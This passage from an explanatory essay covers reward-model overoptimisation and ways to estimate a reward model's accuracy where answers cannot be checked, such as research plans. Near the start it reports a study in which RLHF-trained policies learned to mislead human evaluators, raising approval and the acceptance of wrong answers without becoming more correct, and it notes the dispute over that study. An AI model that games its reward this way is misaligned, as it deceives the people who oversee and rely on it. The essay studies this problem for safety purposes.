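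The researchers trained the reading policy with either of two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar questions and arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

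Training hardly changed how often the policies were right, but people's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The table shows how often people misjudged an answer and how often they accepted a wrong one, before and after training. The acceptance rates for wrong answers cover only questions that the policy got wrong both times.

| Task | All errors, before | All errors, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
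|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing when there are two options. In programming, people's accuracy was 14 points lower on the trained policy's programs than on the untrained policy's, so measuring it before training would have overestimated it afterward. People spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers rewarded a policy for being correct, it got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

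The reading results are in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (word fragments), although the average story has about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the text the policy was given. The reward models were not given any of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

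Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, showed the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and let the policy reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the gain came from the full stories. They didn't repeat the human study or the version with the specialised reward model. For programming, they found that the code had cut short roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun the training.

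This seriously weakens the study as evidence about ordinary training on questions that the policy and reward model have enough information to answer. The study may be more relevant to uncheckable tasks. A reward model that scores research plans can't see how the experiments would turn out, just as the reward models in the original study couldn't see the story. A policy can still get a higher score from such a reward model by becoming more persuasive, and people with only a few minutes per answer may be persuaded too. The analogy is loose, because a plan usually contains more relevant information than a story cut to a tenth of its length.

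### Stopping early

Developers can limit how far they optimise by using a smaller n, ending training early or adding a penalty for KL divergence. These limits reduce the damage, but *PIRA* (2025), which proposes a different kind of reward model, points out that they often keep the policy from improving as much as it could.

The penalty may have no more effect than stopping training early. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold judge's score depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty, although they caution that this could change with other training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their 14B judge, and the policies overoptimised at all four.

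A team with a checker can follow true quality during training and stop at the peak. Without one, it sees only a rising score, and a stopping point borrowed from a checkable task may be wrong because the peak may be somewhere else. In the invented example above, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak was at the best of about 150 answers. Suppose those values are for programs, and research plans have the same $\beta$ but an $\alpha$ of only 0.5. The peak for plans is then at $d = 1$, or the best of about 6. At the best of 150, the formula gives $2 \times (0.5 - 0.5) = 0$, so using the best stopping point for programs would leave no improvement in plans.

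Theory gives some guidance on where to stop. Aouad and colleagues used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models from a different family, and found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no gain and risks harm. Since the logarithm grows so slowly, extra data supports only a little more optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the achievable improvement by about 41%.

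The full theory replaces $M$ with $pM$, where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This share roughly measures how much comparisons on one prompt help with another. With 300,000 comparisons, the suggested limit on $K$ is about 8.0 if $p$ is 1% and 3.4 if $p$ is 0.01%. If a team's comparisons are mostly about programs, $p$ is probably small for research plans, but the team would need verdicts on plans to find out how small. The theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, so it leaves out systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

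Removing a known bias doesn't necessarily prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods like DPO, which train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. As judged by GPT-4, quality followed the same curve as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

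### Retraining on new answers

Another remedy is to collect fresh judgements on the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model on them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists this among the main approaches in use. If the policy has started inventing pilot studies, the new answers will contain enough of them for someone to notice and mark down. The endless Pong rallies in the work by Christiano and colleagues came from a run without fresh judgements.

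Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a team splits reinforcement learning into $k$ equal stages and retrains the reward model at each one, the final score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

With $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 3$, four stages would add about 1.04. This estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances can be summed. The researchers tested neither assumption. Retraining also doesn't reduce the random noise that they associate with $\alpha$.

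The estimate assumes that the new labels are right. A checker can label new programs as reliably as it labelled the old ones, so a team can retrain often and measure whether each round helped. But human labels may get worse as training goes on. If people accept more of a policy's wrong answers after training, as Wen and colleagues found, then retraining on their verdicts will teach the reward model to accept those answers too. The team might then take the agreement between the reward model and the labellers as a sign that retraining had worked.

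### Combining several reward models

A team can also train several reward models and use the lowest or average score, so that a policy has to exploit mistakes in more than one of them. Suppose each of three reward models badly overrates 1 answer in 1,000, and the team uses the lowest score. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three overrate only one answer in a billion, and best-of-1,000 will almost never find it. If a tenth of each model's mistakes are common to all three, they all overrate about 1 answer in 10,000, and best-of-1,000 will return such an answer nearly 10% of the time, compared with 63% for a single reward model. A team that assumed the mistakes were unrelated would therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

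Real reward models share mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which groups of reward models held up better when their underlying language models came from separate training runs than when the reward models differed only in the final stage of training. Even the more varied groups shared some failures. The review also cites a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving used disagreement within a group to choose which answers people should label next. This worked no better than choosing at random.

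When a task has a checker, a team can count how often all the reward models are wrong at once and replace one if that happens too often. Research plans have no checker, so the team can count only how often the models disagree. If three reward models all approve a plan, they may all be right or they may share a blind spot, and the team can't tell which by adding a fourth model trained on similar data.

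## How can transfer be tested when the target domain has no answers?

A team that can't count a reward model's mistakes on research plans can still gather evidence about how many it makes. The team can practise predicting the error rate in domains that have answers, look for contradictions in the reward model's verdicts on plans, or pay experts to judge some plans carefully. Garg and colleagues proved that any estimate made without labels needs an assumption. The methods below make different assumptions, so one may reveal an error that another misses.

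### Predicting the score in a checkable domain

In the earlier example, a reward model scored 95%, 92%, 90%, 88% and 85% in five domains. The team can hide one score at a time and predict it from the average of the other four. For the domain with 95%, the prediction is 88.75%, which is 6.25 points too low. Across all five domains, the predictions are off by an average of 3.5 points. The team now knows roughly how wrong this method tends to be, and can check whether another method does better, such as one that accounts for answer length.

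A debate experiment shows how such a prediction can succeed for one question and fail for another. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Earlier experiments had mostly used one reading task, in which the debaters could see a long story and the judge couldn't. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four language models took turns as the judge.

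Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Judges did better with debate in every type of task, as the earlier reading experiments suggested they would. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports the same pattern across three studies with human and LLM judges. But Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

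It is more useful to compare debate with a judge that answers alone. On the three reading tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest. On five tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, including mathematics and logic, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate. A team that tested debate only on stories and expected the same results elsewhere would have been right about other reading tasks but mostly wrong about mathematics.

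The likely explanation is that debaters can help most when they have seen something the judge hasn't. The researchers tested one set of hard science questions with and without an expert's explanation that only the debaters could read. A team could copy this design to separate the effect of hidden evidence from the effect of the subject. In a debate about a research plan, neither side knows how the experiment will turn out, so plans may be more like the mathematics tasks than the reading ones.

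The study also included consultants that chose which answer to defend. They chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions but only 71% of the questions with images, so a judge that always believed its consultant would get those same scores. The actual judges were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. A judge's score in one domain may therefore mostly measure how often its consultant is right there.

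A judge can make mistakes for different reasons even on tasks of the same type. The researchers read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. On a logic task, 11 of the 12 mistakes were the judge's own logical errors. On a task about common misconceptions, 6 of the 12 came from ambiguous questions.

Predicting hidden scores relies on the same assumption as Laplace's rule, so it would miss an error that appears only where there is no checker. A harder test is to use scores from domains where checking takes little effort to predict scores in domains where it takes a lot. If the predictions get worse as checking takes more effort, the team should expect a larger prediction error for plans.

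### Training without answers that somebody has

Paul Christiano's 2021 forum post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposes a related experiment. A language model has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. People who speak only English want it to answer questions about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar in a textbook and about word meanings in a dictionary, but they can't check its answers about tone, such as whether a speaker sounds angry or sad.

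The model has presumably learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. The experimenters train it to answer questions about grammar and meaning correctly, then test whether its answers about tone are also accurate. Bilingual speakers know the correct answers about tone but withhold them until the end.

Tone might simply be harder than grammar, so Christiano suggests comparing two models on the same category, one trained on that category and one not. A team could train one reward model on programs and proofs and another on programs, proofs and exam answers, then compare the scores they give to exam answers.

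He prefers three to five categories to a thousand, because the real problem involves a few large jumps. People can answer some questions quickly, some with careful thought, some only after very thorough analysis, and some not at all.

Christiano guessed that training on two categories wouldn't be enough. He proposed also rewarding plausible answers about tone, since even someone who speaks no French can tell that a dictionary definition doesn't answer whether the author is angry or sad. After this training, the model should give either true answers about tone or false but convincing ones, and the bilingual speakers can check which it gives.

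In the comments, one reader put the chance of a negative result above 80%, while Christiano had put the chance of a strong positive one at about 50%. They agreed that a negative result would count against relying on honesty to carry over to new questions. It wouldn't count against methods that help people check more questions themselves, such as having a model summarise the arguments on both sides.

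The commenter expected that rewarding plausibility would make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, which could hide the problem. Christiano replied that each added check rules out more kinds of wrong answer, so with enough checks, telling the truth might be the easiest way to pass them all. The commenter doubted this because a coherent but often wrong model could pass the same checks as a completely honest one, and so could every model in between.

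Another commenter warned that the result might be hard to interpret. Suppose two models each give incoherent answers 10% of the time. The model trained on correct answers about tone also gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, while the model trained only to be coherent gives them 17% of the time. Christiano would tentatively have called this a negative result, though he agreed that it would matter how the results changed with larger models.

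The model trained with the answers is wrong 20% of the time, compared with 27% for the one trained without them. If the original model was wrong 60% of the time (an invented figure), training with the answers cut the error rate by 40 percentage points and training without them cut it by 33. That might count as successful transfer of skill, but a team that wants to know the error rate needs a method that would have predicted the 27%.

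Christiano worried most about his own example because a language model has probably read many honest answers to questions about French and few convincing false ones. Honesty might then come easily in the experiment but not on questions no person can answer. He suggested also trying games such as StarCraft, with a model that has read nothing about the game.

### Waiting for the answer

Some tasks are uncheckable only until their answers arrive, so a team can record a reward model's verdicts now and grade them later. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast 50 quantities, including sports records, for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. They couldn't grade the forecasts then, but anyone could now grade the ones for 2025. The 2025 error rate would probably understate the error rate for 2040, because distant years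 are usually harder to forecast. The 2028 answers will give some idea of how quickly accuracy falls.

A delayed check works only if the model couldn't have seen the answer, so Fluri and colleagues removed questions from an existing forecasting dataset if the answers were due before 2025. A model may also have seen the results of old research plans, but a team that waits for new results may have replaced the reward model by the time they arrive.

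The reward model's verdicts can also affect which answers become known. If a laboratory carries out only the plans the model ranks highest, its estimates of the model's accuracy will have verification bias, so it should also carry out some plans chosen at random.

Mathematics allows a faster version of this test, because people can write a proof in ordinary language and later translate it into a formal language that a proof assistant can check. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts, only some of which had machine-checked proofs. To use such a collection, a team would score every manuscript from its ordinary text alone, before anyone formalised the rest. It would then randomly choose which of the rest to formalise, because the manuscripts that already have formal proofs may be the easiest to formalise, or the ones that the system was most likely to get right.

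The test would also have to account for proofs that mathematicians try and fail to formalise. Suppose the reward model approves 50 randomly chosen manuscripts. Mathematicians formalise 40 of them, find a fatal error in 4, and give up on the other 6. The share of approved proofs that are wrong is then between 8% and 20%, depending on how many of those 6 are wrong. Someone also has to check that each formal theorem matches the original, because a proof assistant will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

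This would be a good test of how a reward model judges whole arguments, but it would miss any weakness that matters only when a plan can fail even though the argument for it is sound.

### Looking for contradictions

Evaluators can sometimes tell that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. If the model puts Argentina's chance of getting through the group stage below 50%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

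The general procedure is to find inputs whose correct answers must follow a known rule, such as two probabilities that must add up to 1, and count how often the model's answers break it. In one study using forecasting questions, GPT-4 broke the rule by a wide margin in 10.9% of cases that asked about an event and its opposite, 12.5% of cases that reworded a question, and 58.8% of cases that tested Bayes' rule, which relates conditional probabilities. Later models may do better, but the method doesn't depend on the model being tested.

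They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Mirroring a chess position or rotating one without pawns shouldn't change who is winning, but it changed Leela's estimate of a player's chances by up to 69%. Only 0.09% of rotated or mirrored positions without pawns changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a search for bad cases found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, so a low failure rate on random examples can be misleading.

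The simplest check for an LLM judge is to show it the same two plans in both orders. Suppose its choice changes with the order for 12 of 100 pairs. If one plan in each pair is better, one of the two verdicts on each of those 12 pairs is wrong, so at least 12 of the 200 verdicts, or 6%, are mistakes. The true error rate could be much higher, because this count leaves out pairs where the judge chose the worse plan both times.

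A reward model that scores each answer separately passes this check automatically, so a team would need another. An experiment by Fluri and colleagues suggests a good one. They asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5 switched from refusing bail to granting it when the record got worse. A team could similarly remove the control group from a research plan and check that the reward model's score doesn't rise. This is a planted flaw, but the team only has to assume that removing the control group makes the plan worse.

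Consistency checks are least useful for catching systematic errors, which a team should worry about most. A reward model that always prefers the longer plan will prefer it in either order, and may still prefer it when both plans are reworded. Training a model to pass a check doesn't help much either. When GPT-4 was prompted to consider each question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious contradictions between rewordings of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. If a team trains its reward model to be consistent, it should keep some checks out of training.

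### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another approach needs several models but no answers in the target domain. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested image classifiers on unfamiliar pictures, such as photos with artificial fog. They measured how often each pair of neural networks agreed on the original pictures and how often the pair agreed on the new ones.

For many kinds of new picture, the points for different pairs lay close to a straight line. When they did, the networks' accuracies on the original and new pictures lay close to nearly the same line:

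$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new pictures}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on original pictures}) + b.$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is a function that spreads out values near 0% and 100%. The researchers could estimate $a$ and $b$ from agreement, without labelling any new pictures. For foggy photos, they estimated $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$. With these values, a network that gets 95% of clear photos right should get about 88% of foggy ones right. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87%.

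On foggy photos, a refined version of the method had an average error of 1.5 percentage points. The paper says that errors stay within 2 points wherever the line holds, but its table lists 3.9 points for one such dataset. Errors were about 5 points on images of cancer tissue and photos from wildlife cameras, where neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line. A team could have seen that the agreement points were scattered and known not to trust those estimates. The other methods tested mostly did worse on the same images, and had no similar sign that their estimates were unreliable.

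A team could do the same with a group of reward models by measuring how often they agree on pairs of programs and on pairs of plans. But in the original experiment only the inputs changed, and the correct label for a dog was the same with or without fog. If the standard for a good answer also changes, the reward models may keep agreeing with each other while all applying the old standard.

Models can also agree because they share mistakes. In *NepPlural* (2026), three language models sorted comments about Nepali migration into categories. When they had to choose a category for every comment, they agreed with each other but scored only 0.47 to 0.49 against human labels, where 1 is perfect. A person scored 0.80. Letting the models decline to choose raised their scores to between 0.67 and 0.75. Someone who checked only whether the models agreed would have accepted the bad labels.

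The problem may be growing. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared the sentences that readers and models pick out from documents. Chance-corrected agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for models from 2024 to 0.178 for models from 2026, more than four times the level for two human readers. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but stopped at about the level for two readers.

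Baek and colleagues' method allows for some of this, because it measures agreement in both domains. It fails when reward models share more of their mistakes on plans than on programs. This could easily happen, since the fact that decides between two plans may be missing from both. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar point, that measures based only on what a language model can observe in the text leave out other differences between domains.

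### Getting labels from the model itself

Instead of estimating an accuracy, a team can try to get better verdicts on plans and compare the reward model's verdicts with them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) did this by searching for a set of labels that fit together. Their score for a set of labelled examples, $D$, is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D).$$

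$P(D)$ is high if a language model can easily predict each label from all the others, and $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The search typically starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, so it doesn't get stuck.

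The researchers tested the method on a task that models do much better than people, which was to read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and say which was the man's. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the true answers were known. Five annotators got 60% right on a sample of 100 test items. The method got 80% right, the same as training on the true answers.

This is a better imitation of an uncheckable task than most, because people couldn't have supplied good labels. The researchers then built a task on which they expected the method to fail. They pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. Nothing in the question indicated that the sun mattered, so the labels that were most coherent to the model reflected some other idea of a good poem.

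The method therefore assumes that the model already represents the right concept and that no other concept fits the examples equally well. For research plans, the search could label plans by whether they sound like good science instead of whether they will work. Those labels could be just as coherent, so the search would not reveal the error. Canavan and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind when they made a feature other than truth prominent.

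The researchers also used the method to train a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, and compared the resulting assistant with one trained on human labels. The two scored about the same on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. But the reward model used for Claude 4 Opus produced the scores, so this comparison has the usual weakness of a gold judge.

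### Paying for expert verdicts

The most direct method is to have experts slowly judge a random sample of the pairs of plans that the reward model has to judge. This removes the need to predict the model's accuracy in one domain from its accuracy in another. But the experts have to be right, and there are usually few of them.

Suppose experts judge 100 pairs and the reward model agrees with them on 74. For a share $p$ of $n$ pairs, the usual margin of error is

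$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which here is about 9 percentage points. If the experts are always right, the reward model's accuracy is probably between 65% and 83%. That is precise enough to rule out an accuracy of 90% but not to distinguish 70% from 80%. Halving the margin would take 400 pairs.

Now suppose that each expert picks the better plan only 80% of the time. A perfect reward model would agree with them on 80% of pairs, not 100%. If the expert's accuracy is $e$, the reward model's accuracy is $a$, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on a share

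$$g = ae + (1-a)(1-e)$$

of the pairs. With $e = 0.8$ and $g = 0.74$, this gives $a = 0.9$. So the reward model is better than it looked, and better than the experts. However, the margin of error also grows, because we have to divide it by $2e-1$, or 0.6. It is now about 14 points, which puts the accuracy anywhere from 76% to 100%.

With less accurate judges, a sample of this size is almost useless. The annotators who guessed bloggers' genders were right 60% of the time. If the judges were only that accurate, $2e-1$ would be 0.2 and the margin would be almost 50 points.

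The team also has to estimate how accurate its experts are, which it can do by having a second expert judge the same pairs. Two experts who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs. But because of sampling error, 68% agreement on 100 pairs is consistent with experts who are each right anywhere from 71% to 87% of the time.

If the team can collect 300 verdicts, it is better to spend most of them on different pairs than to have three experts vote on each of 100 pairs. A majority of three such experts is right about 90% of the time, but for a reward model with 90% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 10 points, compared with 8 points for single verdicts on 300 different pairs. Two experts need to judge the same pair only often enough to estimate the experts' accuracy.

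All of this depends on the experts' mistakes being unrelated to the reward model's. If a well-written plan can mislead both, some of their agreement is on the wrong answer. Without assuming how their mistakes are related, we can say only that the reward model's accuracy differs from its rate of agreement with the experts by no more than the experts' error rate. With 74% agreement and experts who are wrong 20% of the time, the reward model's accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, before allowing for sampling error. Judging more pairs wouldn't narrow that range.

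More accurate experts would narrow it, as would experts who make different mistakes from the reward model. The team could give the experts information the reward model didn't have, such as the results of a small pilot experiment. Some disagreement will remain because experts value different things, and in those pairs neither verdict is a mistake. Asking the experts for their reasons would help separate those pairs from the ones where somebody has overlooked a problem.

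If the team then trains a policy against the reward model, it needs a new sample, drawn from the trained policy's plans.
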